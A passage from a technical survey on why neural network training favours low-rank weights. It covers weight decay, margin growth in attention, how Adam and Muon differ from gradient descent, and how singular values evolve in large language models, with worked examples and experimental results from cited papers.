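The preference for low rank can be seen by comparing two matrices with the same sum of squared entries. The 2-by-2 matrix of ones and the matrix √2·I both have a sum of 4, so weight decay on a single matrix penalizes them equally. The matrix of ones has singular values 2 and 0, while both singular values of √2·I are √2. When each matrix is written as a product of two factors, half the sum of the factors' squared entries has a minimum of 2 for the matrix of ones and about 2.83 for √2·I.

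In an attention head, this applies to the query-key product W_QᵀW_K and the value-output product W_OW_V. Weight decay also drives the factors toward the even split. For one channel with gains p and q, the earlier growth equations become

dp/dt = q(s − pq) − λp and dq/dt = p(s − pq) − λq.

The difference p² − q² now shrinks as e^(−2λt) instead of staying constant. Once the gains are equal, the strength a = pq follows

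da/dt = 2a(s − λ − a).

A channel whose strength s in the data is above λ ends at s − λ, and a weaker channel shrinks to zero. With strengths of 4 and 1 in the data and λ = 2, the product ends with strengths 2 and 0. A single matrix under the same penalty would end with each strength at s/(1 + λ), or 1.33 and 0.33, so it would keep rank two.

Weight decay can turn a delay in learning a local rule into a permanent failure. In the earlier copying task with 100 correlated inputs, the training signal was 10.9 for the average and 0.9 for each of the other directions. With weight decay λ = 1, a two-layer network learns the average to a strength of 0.91 and never learns the other directions. A single matrix with the same weight decay would learn each of them to a strength of 0.47.

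Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that for any differentiable loss, weight decay on a matrix product's factors gives the same local minima as a nuclear-norm penalty on the product, among products of the rank that the factors allow. Under gradient flow, the difference between the two penalties vanishes exponentially as long as the weights stay bounded, so the pressure toward low rank starts well before training converges. AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, shrinks the weights separately from the gradient update. They show only that, under simplifying assumptions, its equilibrium points match those of an ordinary penalty of a different strength.

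### Rank in trained attention layers

To test the theory, Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with AdamW and varied weight decay only in the attention layers. They measured the share of singular values needed to reach 95 percent of the nuclear norm. Stronger decay lowered this share in a two-layer model that recalled paired tokens, in a vision transformer, and in a language model with 125 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens.

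Some weight decay in the attention layers improved the language model, but too much hurt it. The researchers tested each attention setting with five feed-forward settings. At every feed-forward setting, raising the attention decay from 0 to 0.1 lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.05 to 0.11, and raising it further to 0.25 increased perplexity by 0.03 to 0.12. Decay in the feed-forward layers had a larger effect and kept helping up to 0.25, the highest value they tried. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of rank, since weight decay also changes the size of the weights and the course of training.

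Kobayashi and colleagues also examined LLaMA 2, a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters. Corresponding rows of its query and key matrices had nearly equal norms, and half the sum of the squared weights nearly matched the nuclear norm of the matrices' product. Both results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that weight decay lowered the rank. Wide random matrices of equal scale nearly meet both conditions before training, and gradient flow on a product preserves this balance even without weight decay. The theorem also requires the loss to depend on the query and key matrices only through one fixed product, which isn't true of LLaMA 2 because it uses rotary position encoding.

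*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker effect at larger scale. Its OLMo-2 models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With the common default of λ = 0.1, attention's query-key and value-output products both stayed close to the full rank that the head size allows. At λ = 1, the rank of the query-key product fell by about half, while the value-output product stayed near full rank. In Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-output product collapsed only above λ = 1, and performance dropped sharply with it. The two studies' results at 0.1 need not conflict, because how much the weights shrink also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

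Stronger decay than the default could still be useful. Han and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models on 140 tokens per parameter, and validation loss was 2.609 with λ = 0.1 and 2.621 with λ = 0.3. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the λ = 0.3 model did better. They suggest that lower rank in the query-key product may help a model adapt, but stronger decay also reduced overfitting and made the representations easier to separate with a linear classifier, which could also explain the improvement. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that the theory linking weight decay to low rank doesn't explain how low rank affects performance on new data.

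### Weight decay and merged models

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, study when two separately trained networks can be merged into one by adding their weights. They start from points where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, so λθ = −∇L(θ). Each weight matrix is then a multiple of its own loss gradient and has the same rank as that gradient. In a deep linear network with one output, the backpropagated error at each layer has the same direction for every example, so each gradient is a single outer product and every matrix before the last layer has rank one.

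The merging result concerns two tasks whose inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other. When a network with one hidden layer is trained on one task, each gradient step changes the rows of the first weight matrix only by combinations of that task's training inputs. The first layer's response to an input perpendicular to all of them therefore comes only from the initial weights, and weight decay multiplies that response by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the weight decay coefficient. In one set of experiments, η was 1, λ was 0.0001 and training took 100,000 steps, which reduces this response to less than 0.005 percent of its initial size. Each network then barely responds to the other task's inputs, so adding the two networks' weights preserves both functions.

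The guarantee weakens quickly, though, when inputs from different tasks overlap. If the inputs have length one and the largest dot product between inputs from different tasks is ε, the bound on the error grows to about ε/λ. At λ = 0.0001, an overlap of 0.001 allows an error of about 10. The result for deep ReLU networks requires exactly perpendicular inputs and convergence to a stationary point. It also assumes that, at some point in training, each network's outputs agree with the labels on a weighted average over the training examples, and that the smallest positive activations don't shrink to zero.

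Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori attribute successful merging to low rank, but the argument for one hidden layer only requires each network to ignore the other task's inputs, even if each task's inputs span many directions. In their tests on small ReLU networks, the merged network did well on both tasks when the two tasks' inputs were perpendicular and weight decay was strong enough, and its weight matrices had low stable rank. They also found low stable ranks in pretrained language models, including Phi-2 and GPT-J, but didn't merge those models. Low stable rank is compatible with the nearly full rank that Han and colleagues found, because stable rank depends mostly on the largest singular values.

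### Why weights keep growing

Even without weight decay, training can keep changing a model after it classifies every training example correctly. Suppose a linear classifier predicts a label y of 1 or −1 from the sign of wᵀx, and its loss on each example is e^(−m), where m = ywᵀx is the margin. Once every margin is positive, doubling w always lowers the loss, so no finite w minimizes it and the weights grow without limit.

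As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. Suppose one example has a margin of 1 per unit of weight norm and another has 2. When the norm is 5, the first contributes about 150 times as much error signal as the second, and when the norm is 10, about 22,000 times as much. The direction of the weight vector w therefore approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, the smallest w that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

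Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, apply this idea to choosing tokens. They fix everything in a one-layer model except the query and key weights. Each token in a training sequence then has a fixed score for how strongly it supports the correct label. The head outputs a weighted average of the tokens, so the loss is lowest when all the attention is on the token with the best score. Softmax always leaves some weight on the others, so the query-key product W has to grow without limit to approach this loss. In the simplest case, its direction approaches the smallest W that satisfies

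zᵀW(x_best − xₜ) ≥ 1

for every other token xₜ in every sequence, where z is the token that supplies the query. If the token vectors have at least as many entries as there are training sequences and competing tokens per sequence, such a W exists for almost all datasets.

Gradient descent doesn't always select the best token. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that if W starts large and close to a direction that selects a token that is better than its closest competitors, training can converge to that direction even if the sequence contains a better token. Further training then sharpens attention to the wrong token.

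### Separate and merged queries and keys

Which W counts as smallest depends on which weights training changes. If training changes W directly, the relevant size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If it changes W_Q and W_K separately, the relevant size is ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²). By the identity above, the smallest value of this expression for a given W is the nuclear norm of W.

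The two criteria can lead to different matrices. Suppose the training sequences require the upper-left entry of a 2-by-2 matrix W to be at least 2 and the two off-diagonal entries to be at least 1, but don't constrain the lower-right entry.

| Lower-right entry | Rank | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.45 | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest when the unconstrained entry is 0, while the nuclear norm is smallest when it is 0.5, which makes the matrix rank one. Separate queries and keys would therefore assign a nonzero score to a combination of features that no training sequence tested.

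For separate matrices, Tarzanagh and colleagues prove the nuclear-norm result only for the regularization path. This path consists of the best weights under a size limit as the limit goes to infinity, and gradient descent need not follow it. But in their small experiments, gradient descent on separate matrices did approach the nuclear-norm solution. Low rank alone wouldn't distinguish the two criteria, because the solution's rank can't exceed the number of training sequences under either one.

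Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the nuclear-norm result for gradient flow itself in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*. They first assume that the query and key matrices are diagonal. As in the earlier diagonal theorem, each entry of the product then grows multiplicatively, which favors a product with few large entries. Their result doesn't conflict with the failure of the nuclear-norm conjecture for matrix completion, where the loss and constraints are different.

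Extending the proof to full matrices requires much stronger assumptions about the data. The best tokens of different sequences must be perpendicular, each query must be parallel to its sequence's best token, and the remaining tokens must form symmetric pairs. The singular directions of the initial weights must also line up with the data. Sheen and colleagues also require queries and keys to have at least as many entries as the token vectors, whereas those in the original transformer had far fewer.

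### Matching a token and copying the next

This bias can favor the intended rule. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a retrieval task that leaves little room for shortcuts. Each prompt is a list of independent random vectors followed by a query correlated with only one of them. The model must output the vector right after the match. The vectors change in every prompt, so memorizing pairs doesn't help, and the matching vector can be identified only by its correlation with the query.

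Transformers learned the task after a plateau in the loss. When the loss dropped, a previous-token head appeared in an earlier layer, and an induction head, which finds the match and copies what follows, appeared in a later one. This happened in every successful run, in models with 2 to 32 layers. Models without attention, such as Hyena and S4, still had a much higher loss after 30 times as many training steps.

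Gonon and colleagues analyzed the last stage of learning in a simplified problem, where the query is an exact copy of the matching vector, the previous-token head and the value matrix are fixed, and training changes only the merged query-key matrix. The loss is squared error, which finite weights could bring to zero if a weighted average of the wrong vectors equaled the target. When the vectors have enough entries, such an average almost never exists. Let a be the attention weight on the correct vector and γ the distance from the target to the nearest weighted average of the others. The output is then at least (1 − a)γ from the target, so the loss can approach zero only if a approaches 1.

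Under further conditions, the query-key matrix provably approaches the maximum-margin direction in Frobenius norm, so attention becomes steadily more concentrated on the match. In one run with 16-dimensional vectors, four vectors per prompt and eight training prompts, the matrix closely aligned with this direction within 40,000 steps. In other settings, the cosine similarity generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95, and it was unclear whether the matrix was approaching this direction slowly or converging to a different one.

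The successful run isn't evidence that low rank helps retrieval. With eight training prompts, the maximum-margin matrix has rank at most eight, so at least eight of the 16 directions in which a new query can vary have no effect on its output. The theorem also doesn't cover separate query and key matrices.

### How far practical training gets

The proofs for gradient-based training all describe the limit of infinite training. Their other main assumptions differ.

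| Setting | Loss | Initial weights | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged matrix | Decreasing and smooth | Large and close to the final direction | The selected tokens score higher than their closest competitors |
| Separate matrices | Exponential | Any scale, but with a product of zero for diagonal matrices and a low enough initial loss | Competing tokens have equal scores, and the direction converges |
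| Match-and-copy, merged matrix | Squared error | No particular scale | The loss goes to zero, and the relative influence of the examples settles |

Margins grow slowly. In the match-and-copy theorem, they grow as half the logarithm of the number of steps, so raising the smallest margin by 1 eventually takes about 7.4 times as many steps. Weight decay can stop this growth. In language-model pretraining, the model often sees each text only once, and the context usually doesn't determine the next token, so the loss stays well above zero. The maximum-margin limit is therefore more relevant to long training on small datasets that the model can fit completely.

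In grokking, a network starts to generalize long after memorizing its training data. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97, with a strong weight decay of 1. Every run memorized the training examples within 250 steps, but those that generalized took 6,500 to 21,000 steps to reach 95 percent test accuracy. In these runs, the effective rank of the first feed-forward matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after the network reached that accuracy. It fell by about 60 percent in total, compared with 15 to 23 percent in runs that never generalized.

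Weight decay had the opposite effect on rank in a second network, with one hidden layer and no attention. Late in training, the network's largest singular value doubled while the 63 weakest of its 128 directions kept their size. This lowered the effective rank by 14.9 percent without weight decay but by only 0.5 percent with a decay of 0.1, because decay limited the growth of the leading directions. The network still used the weaker directions, since keeping its outputs within 10 percent required at least 122 of the 128.

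Mehendale and Chopra then tested whether low rank causes generalization by limiting the rank of the transformer's matrices from the start of training. Factoring a matrix changes training even at full rank, so they compared each limited matrix with a full-rank factored one. Limiting the first feed-forward matrix to rank 32, 24 or 16 never made generalization come earlier on average, even though the trained solution needed at most 13 directions. Limiting the rank of the token embeddings prevented 15 of 20 runs from generalizing.

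## How Adam and Muon change the bias

Most of the theory so far describes plain gradient descent, but researchers usually train transformers with Adam or, more recently, Muon. Both rescale the gradient before each step, which changes how fast weak directions grow relative to strong ones. Rescaling can remove the delay before a network learns a local rule, but also the head start gradient descent gives a rule shared by many tasks.

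### Three updates from one gradient

Suppose the gradient of a weight matrix has singular values 10 and 1. Gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by the step size, so it moves the weights ten times as far along the first singular direction as along the second.

Muon averages recent gradients, keeps the singular directions of that average and sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so the corresponding directions get steps of the same size. Setting the singular values to 1 in this way is called orthogonalization, and in practice Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications. Theorists usually study an idealized Muon that orthogonalizes the current gradient exactly and does no averaging.

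Adam updates each entry of a weight matrix separately, dividing a running average of the entry's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. An entry whose gradient stays near 10 therefore moves about as fast as one whose gradient stays near 0.1. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each entry's gradient, and so does every later step if the averaging is turned off. Much of the theory of Adam is about these sign updates.

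For a 2×2 gradient with singular values 10 and 1, the effect of a sign update on the weaker singular direction depends on the coordinates. If the singular directions lie along the coordinate axes, the gradient is diagonal and the sign update is the identity matrix, which moves both directions equally. If they lie at 45 degrees to the axes, the gradient has 5.5 on the diagonal and 4.5 off it. All four signs are then positive, so the update is a rank-one matrix of ones that doesn't move the weaker direction.

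| Update (step size 1) | Singular values, directions along the axes | Singular values, directions at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 10, 1 | 10, 1 |
| Idealized Muon | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Sign update | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) treats gradient descent, sign updates and idealized Muon as versions of one procedure. Each takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size, but they measure size differently. Gradient descent uses the Frobenius norm, although this determines only the direction of its steps and not their length. Sign updates use the largest absolute entry, and idealized Muon uses the largest singular value.

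### Weak directions finish first under Muon

In a two-layer linear network trained by gradient descent, a channel's growth rate depends on its strength in the data. Under idealized Muon, both layers' gains grow at the same constant rate in every channel until that channel has fitted its direction. From balanced gains and a starting strength a₀, a channel with strength s in the data follows

a(t) = (√a₀ + t)², until a reaches s.

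In the earlier example with s = 4, s = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the weaker channel finishes at t = 0.97. By then the stronger channel has also reached strength 1, a quarter of its target, and it finishes at t = 1.97. Reducing a₀ to 0.000001 delays both channels by only 0.03, whereas under gradient descent the same change greatly lengthened the plateau.

The effective rank of the learned matrix also changes differently under gradient descent and idealized Muon. Under gradient descent, it is about 1.03 at one stage, then rises to 1.65 as the second channel is learned. Under idealized Muon, it stays at 2 until the weaker channel is fully learned, then falls to 1.65.

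*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* derived this equal growth, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* proves a version for two-layer networks with uncorrelated inputs and initial weights already aligned with the data's singular directions. Training has no plateaus because it doesn't pass near the saddle points that slow gradient descent. Equal growth also explains the paper's result that linear-attention heads all learn at the same time. With L layers, a channel that starts near zero grows roughly as t^L, so the channel with s = 4 takes 4 times as long to finish as the one with s = 1 in a single matrix, twice as long with two layers, and 1.6 times as long with three.

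In the earlier copying task, this removes the delay in learning the local rule. With 100 correlated inputs, gradient descent learned the average 12 times sooner than the other 99 directions. All 100 directions end at strength 1, so idealized Muon would finish learning them at the same time.

### Rotating the hidden coordinates

Adam's dependence on coordinates matters for factored weights because their hidden coordinates are arbitrary. If W = UVᵀ and Q is a rotation, replacing U with UQ and V with VQ changes both factors but not W, since UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ. In an attention head, this corresponds to rotating the queries and keys together. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, works out which optimizers learn the same W after such a rotation.

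If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the gradient for U is GV. From the rotated start it is GVQ, so a step of gradient descent gives

UQ − ηGVQ = (U − ηGV)Q.

The same holds for V, so the second run remains a rotated copy of the first, and W is identical in both at every step. Muon has this property too, because rotating the gradient rotates the orthogonalized update in the same way.

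Sign updates depend on how the hidden coordinates are rotated. Suppose the gradient for U is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, so that its sign update is the identity. If we rotate the hidden coordinates by 30 degrees, take the signs, and rotate the result back, the update has 1.37 in both diagonal entries, and 0.37 and −0.37 in the others. Singh proves that any rule applying the same nonlinear function to every entry of the gradient also depends on the rotation. If we only reorder the coordinates or flip their signs, Adam gives the same update after we convert back to the original coordinates.

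Singh also uses an existing theorem about symmetric functions to describe all the rules that do respect rotation. If a rule uses only the current gradient M of one factor, its update must have the form H(MMᵀ)M, where the matrix H depends only on MMᵀ, which a rotation leaves unchanged. In the simplest cases, the update keeps the singular directions of M and replaces each singular value σ with a number h(σ). Gradient descent has h(σ) = ησ and idealized Muon has h(σ) = η. Both respect rotation, although gradient descent learns directions in sequence and idealized Muon learns them together.

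### Recovering a rank-three matrix

Singh compared nine optimizers on matrix sensing, the problem Gunasekar and colleagues used to study gradient descent. The task was to recover a 40 by 40 matrix of rank three from 462 random measurements, twice the matrix's number of degrees of freedom. The learned matrix was the product of two 40 by 40 factors, so its rank was not restricted, and many higher-rank matrices fit the measurements equally well. Training started from weights with a standard deviation of 0.001, used no weight decay, and continued until the loss was below 10⁻⁷. The error is the Frobenius distance between the learned and true matrices, divided by the Frobenius norm of the true matrix.

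| Optimizer | How it rescales the gradient | Respects rotation | Mean error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Equalizes the singular values | Yes | 0.000 | 3.0 |
| Gradient descent | One fixed step size | Yes | 0.131 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | One adaptive step size for all entries | Yes | 0.201 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | Multiplies by matrices built from past gradients | Yes | 0.286 | 7.0 |
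| Lion | Takes the sign of averaged gradients | No | 0.425 | 10.6 |
| Signum | Takes the sign of averaged gradients | No | 0.445 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | Divides each entry by its recent size | No | 0.527 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | Estimates each entry's size from its row and column | No | 0.543 | 10.7 |
| Adam | Divides averaged gradients by each entry's recent size | No | 0.573 | 14.4 |

Over three runs per optimizer, the largest error among optimizers that respect rotation (0.313) was below the smallest among the others (0.337). Signum's solutions had nearly as low an effective rank as Shampoo's but were much further from the true matrix, so low rank alone doesn't mean an optimizer has found the right matrix.

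For each optimizer, the table uses the step size that gave the lowest error. Choosing it requires knowing the true matrix. This matters little for Adam, whose error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of step sizes. Muon's error was 0.915 at a step size of 0.003 and 0.748 at 0.01, but zero to three decimals at 0.03 and 0.1. Muon fitted the measurements in the fewest steps at 0.003, so choosing the step size for speed would have made it look worse than Adam.

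Respecting rotation is neither sufficient nor necessary for good recovery. Singh built a rule that respects rotation but uses the other factor's weights to boost weak directions, and its error was 0.61. Shampoo also respects rotation, but on larger matrices, of size 64 to 256, it did worse than Adam at four of five sizes, with a setting that Singh left untuned. Signum, which doesn't respect rotation, recovered these matrices almost exactly when trained for 40,000 steps instead of 20,000. The other seven optimizers still fell into the same groups on average at every size.

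Muon's advantage over gradient descent also depends on the true matrix having rank exactly three. Singh added weaker directions to the true matrix and measured their share of its squared Frobenius norm.

| Share outside the top three directions | Gradient descent | Muon | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.112 | 0.000 | 0.542 |
| 1% | 0.214 | 0.191 | 0.555 |
| 4% | 0.351 | 0.354 | 0.597 |
| 12% | 0.549 | 0.580 | 0.685 |

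No theorem yet predicts an optimizer's final rank from its function h. The growth equation for idealized Muon describes a target that the data determine completely, so it doesn't explain why Muon recovers the low-rank matrix here. Minimizing the nuclear norm doesn't fully explain the recovery either. In one of the three main runs, Singh found a matrix that fitted the measurements and had a slightly smaller nuclear norm than the true matrix, but Muon still recovered the true one.

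### From Adam to one shared step size

Scalar-Adam differs from Adam only in the denominator. Adam divides each entry by the square root of its own average squared gradient, while scalar-Adam uses one average over all entries of both factors. Dividing the whole gradient by a single number changes the speed of training but not its direction. Singh proves that gradient flow rescaled this way follows the same path as ordinary gradient flow, so results about where that path ends also apply to the rescaled flow. The proof doesn't cover scalar-Adam's running average, which Singh checked only in experiments.

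Singh interpolated between the two optimizers by multiplying Adam's own denominator, raised to the power p, by the shared one, raised to the power 1 − p. As p went from 1 to 0, the error fell from 0.570 through 0.459, 0.348 and 0.260 to 0.201, and the effective rank fell from 14.5 to 5.4. The error also fell at four of five fixed step sizes, so choosing a new step size for each p doesn't explain the improvement. At the largest step size, the error stayed around 0.6.

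A version of Adam with one denominator per row of a factor respects the rotation symmetry but still gives rows different step sizes. Its error was 0.461, which closed about 30 percent of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. The remaining 70 percent came from unequal step sizes that respect the symmetry. Those unequal steps also make Adam fast, because they speed up entries with small gradients. Scalar-Adam needed about eight times as many steps to fit the measurements.

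Singh also tested whether Adam's error depends on the coordinates it starts with. Rotating the initial factors changed Adam's final matrix by about a third of its Frobenius norm. Reordering coordinates and flipping signs moved the initial weights just as far but left the final matrix unchanged except for rounding error. The rotations did not change the average error, as expected, because the initial weights are random and no set of coordinates is special.

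The difference between Adam and gradient descent persists at very small step sizes. Singh trained rank-48 factorizations to fill in missing values in four images that record many wavelengths per pixel. At a step size of 10⁻⁶, scalar-Adam's matrices differed from gradient descent's by less than 0.06 percent, while Adam's differed by 5 to 18 percent. Adam's solutions had a higher effective rank than gradient descent's on three images and a lower one on the fourth. When each optimizer used its best step size, neither consistently predicted the missing values better.

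### Rotated attention heads

To see whether the same symmetry matters in attention, Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two models in a pair started with the same weights, except that Singh applied a random rotation to the queries and keys of each head in one of them. They therefore computed the same function at the start, and saw the same data in the same order.

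Under gradient descent with momentum and under scalar-Adam, the two models stayed the same up to rounding error. Under Adam they differed after one step, and by the end of training their query-key products were 56 percent apart in relative Frobenius distance, though their accuracies were nearly equal. Under Muon, the pairs drifted apart later in training, but so did pairs that differed only by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷, so numerical instability caused the drift rather than the rotation. Rotary position encoding would break the rotational symmetry.

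Each head had 16 dimensions, so the change in a query-key product could have a rank of up to 32. The table gives the average effective rank of this change.

| | Gradient descent with momentum | Scalar-Adam | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1,500 steps | 12.3 | 14.2 | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| At equal training loss | 12.3 | 14.2 | 17.3 | 14.3 |

Adam learned higher-rank changes, but the difference was much smaller than in matrix sensing. These models started from weights of ordinary size, where the low-rank bias is weaker. The rank of Muon's changes depended on when Singh measured it, and was close to scalar-Adam's at the same training loss. All four optimizers reached about 40 percent validation accuracy, so the lower rank brought no visible benefit on this task.

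### Strong and weak shortcuts

In the earlier two-path example, where the shortcut's signal was twice as strong, sign updates give the intended rule a larger share of the prediction than gradient descent does. Every weight grows at the same rate, so two paths that start equal stay equal. Training stops when 2a + b = 1, at a = b = 1/3, and the intended path supplies 33 percent of the prediction. Under gradient descent it supplied 20 percent with ordinary weights and about 2 percent with factored weights starting at 0.001. Adam's running averages don't change the 33 percent, because the shortcut's gradient is always twice the intended path's and Adam's division cancels that factor.

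The shortcut still dominates, so if its sign reverses, the model's output is −1/3 times the correct label. Muon's result would depend on how the weights are grouped into matrices. If a and b are two entries of a single row, the gradient has only one singular direction, and orthogonalizing it changes its length but not the 2-to-1 ratio between its entries. The intended path then supplies 20 percent of the output, as under gradient descent. If the two paths use separate matrices, it supplies 33 percent.

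*The Rich and the Simple* proves a related result for a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights. One class of points forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary is bent. Gradient flow turns every hidden unit toward the first coordinate, which gives a straight boundary. Sign updates take equally large steps in both coordinates, so some units settle at 45 degrees and the boundary bends. The proof uses a linear loss, whose error signal never shrinks. In an experiment with the usual classification loss, Adam's boundary was also bent, but its test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

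The difference was much larger when a shortcut stopped working at test time. Vasudeva and colleagues added a red patch to pictures of the digit 0 and a green patch to pictures of 1 and 2, then swapped the colors in the test images. A two-layer network reached 66.6 percent accuracy with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 86 percent with Adam. They also reused the images that pair a digit with a photograph, but now the photograph always matched the label and the digit matched it only 95 percent of the time. Accuracy in the worst group was 0.8 percent with SGD and 14.2 percent with Adam. It rose to 71.0 and 84.7 percent after they retrained only the last layer on balanced data. The Adam network had therefore learned more about the photographs, even though its original predictions relied mostly on the digits.

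Sign updates settle at 45 degrees because of the coordinate axes, so Adam's advantage may depend on how the data are represented. According to Singh, later work found that rotations can reverse Adam's tendency to learn richer features.

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* reports a similar benefit for Muon on Colored-MNIST, where color matches the digit in 99 percent of training images. The leading singular directions of these images encode color, and weaker ones encode shape. On test images with the opposite colors, Muon did better than signum and normalized gradient descent with momentum, especially early in training. In the paper's linear model, gradient descent and idealized Muon eventually reach the same solution, so Muon has an advantage there only if training stops early.

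In all of these experiments, the shortcut was the stronger signal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* varied its strength instead. The researchers added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, at a location that depended on the digit, so either the shape or the pixel was enough to determine the label. They trained a small convolutional network and tested it on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in a different digit's location.

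With the pixel at its standard brightness, the network trained with SGD relied on shape for much longer than the one trained with Muon. At the end of training, on images where the two cues indicated different classes, the SGD network more often classified by shape and the Muon network by the pixel. A linear classifier could recover both cues from the last hidden layer of either network, so the optimizers differed in how strongly the networks used each cue.

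SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on images showing only the digit when the pixel was dim, and Muon did when it was bright. This fits the growth equations, because learning the stronger signal first helps when that signal is the digit's shape and hurts when it is the pixel. Peak accuracy here is the best at any point in training, so someone without digit-only test images wouldn't know when to stop. The better optimizer also changed with brightness when the pixel matched the label in only 90 or 95 percent of training images, with accuracy measured on images where the pixel and the digit disagreed.

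### Shared structure across tasks

A bias toward the strongest signal can also help a network find a solution that several tasks share. *To Use or not to Use Muon* tested this with a small version of the routing task from *The Neural Race Reduction*. The network connected seven input sources to seven output domains through one 64-by-64 hidden matrix. Each source represented the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of four vectors, and the network had to map each number to the same output vector whatever the source. Training covered 14 of the 49 source-domain pairs.

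The networks trained with SGD and idealized Muon both fitted the training combinations perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right outputs for the 35 combinations left out of training, and its hidden matrix had approximately rank four, the dimension of the task. The idealized Muon network failed on those 35, and its hidden matrix had a much higher effective rank.

Orthogonalization removes the speed advantage that shared pathways have under gradient descent, so separate pathways can grow just as quickly. It may also add rank because it takes full-sized steps along directions the network has nearly fitted, where the remaining gradient is mostly noise. The paper reports the resulting oscillations in linear networks.

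Muon's failure in the routing experiment doesn't contradict Singh's matrix sensing experiment, where Muon recovered a low-rank matrix better than gradient descent did, because the setups differed. Muon's success in matrix sensing required a large enough step size that shrank during training, and it failed with a smaller one. The routing experiment used idealized Muon without momentum and trained on small random batches. It is unclear which of these differences matters most. The failure is also consistent with Singh's symmetry result, which guarantees only that rotating the hidden coordinates won't change the learned product, not that strong directions are learned first or that the final rank is low.

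*To Use or not to Use Muon* found a similar failure in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. The model had to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. It trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. With SGD, it predicted sequences with steps of −2 nearly as well as those with steps of 2. With Muon, it did poorly on steps of −2, and with Adam, it didn't learn the shared rule either. But SGD's success disappeared when the researchers switched from squared error to cross-entropy, or when they added layer normalization or feed-forward layers, all of which are standard in language models.

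## Rank-one updates in large language models

The effects in the earlier sections are clearest in small networks with small initial weights, and some disappear in models closer to those used in practice. In large language models, the evidence for low rank depends on what researchers measure. Trained weight matrices have high rank, and weight changes usually involve many directions, although a few stand out. But after reinforcement learning, researchers can keep only the strongest direction of each matrix's change, amplify it, and preserve nearly all of the improvement on math problems.

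### Singular values during pretraining

Pretraining starts from random matrices and trains them to predict text. According to *SMoA* (2026), Staats and colleagues found that the singular values of the weights in pretrained transformers decline gradually, whereas those of low-rank weights would drop sharply to nearly zero after the first few. They also found that deleting the small singular values can make predictions worse, especially after fine-tuning.

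*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the query, key, value and output matrices of a 12-layer model over 30,000 training steps. For each matrix, it counted how many singular values it takes to reach 99 percent of the sum of their squares. This count fell from about 591 to between 550 and 575, by a similar amount in every layer. A random 768-by-768 matrix has a count of about 592, so by this measure the trained matrices are still much closer to random than to low-rank. Part of the reason may be that much of the random starting matrix remains after training, as it did in the image classifiers of Balzano and colleagues.

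When Andriianov and colleagues pretrained a LLaMA model with 257 million parameters, stronger nuclear-norm penalties lowered its effective rank but raised its validation loss.

Effective rank also varies within a model. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared pretrained models of one architecture family that differed in size, language and training text. Effective rank fell in the last few layers, most of all in attention's output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix, which both add their outputs to the token vectors. The norms of these two matrices, however, rose with depth.

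The relative sizes of the singular values settle early in training. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters and divided each singular value by their sum. In the smallest GPT-2 model, these shares changed quickly for about 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to 4. After that they changed about a hundred times more slowly, although the weights were still far from their final values. Later training therefore seems to change which directions a matrix uses more than how unequal their strengths are. The same pattern appeared with both AdamW and Muon.

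Some of this stability would appear in almost any training run. As a matrix grows, a step of the same size changes its relative singular values less, and the paper's theorem relies on this. The researchers also compared early and final spectra by cosine similarity, which is high for most lists of positive numbers in decreasing order. For example, a list of equal values and a list that falls in a straight line to zero have a similarity of 0.87.

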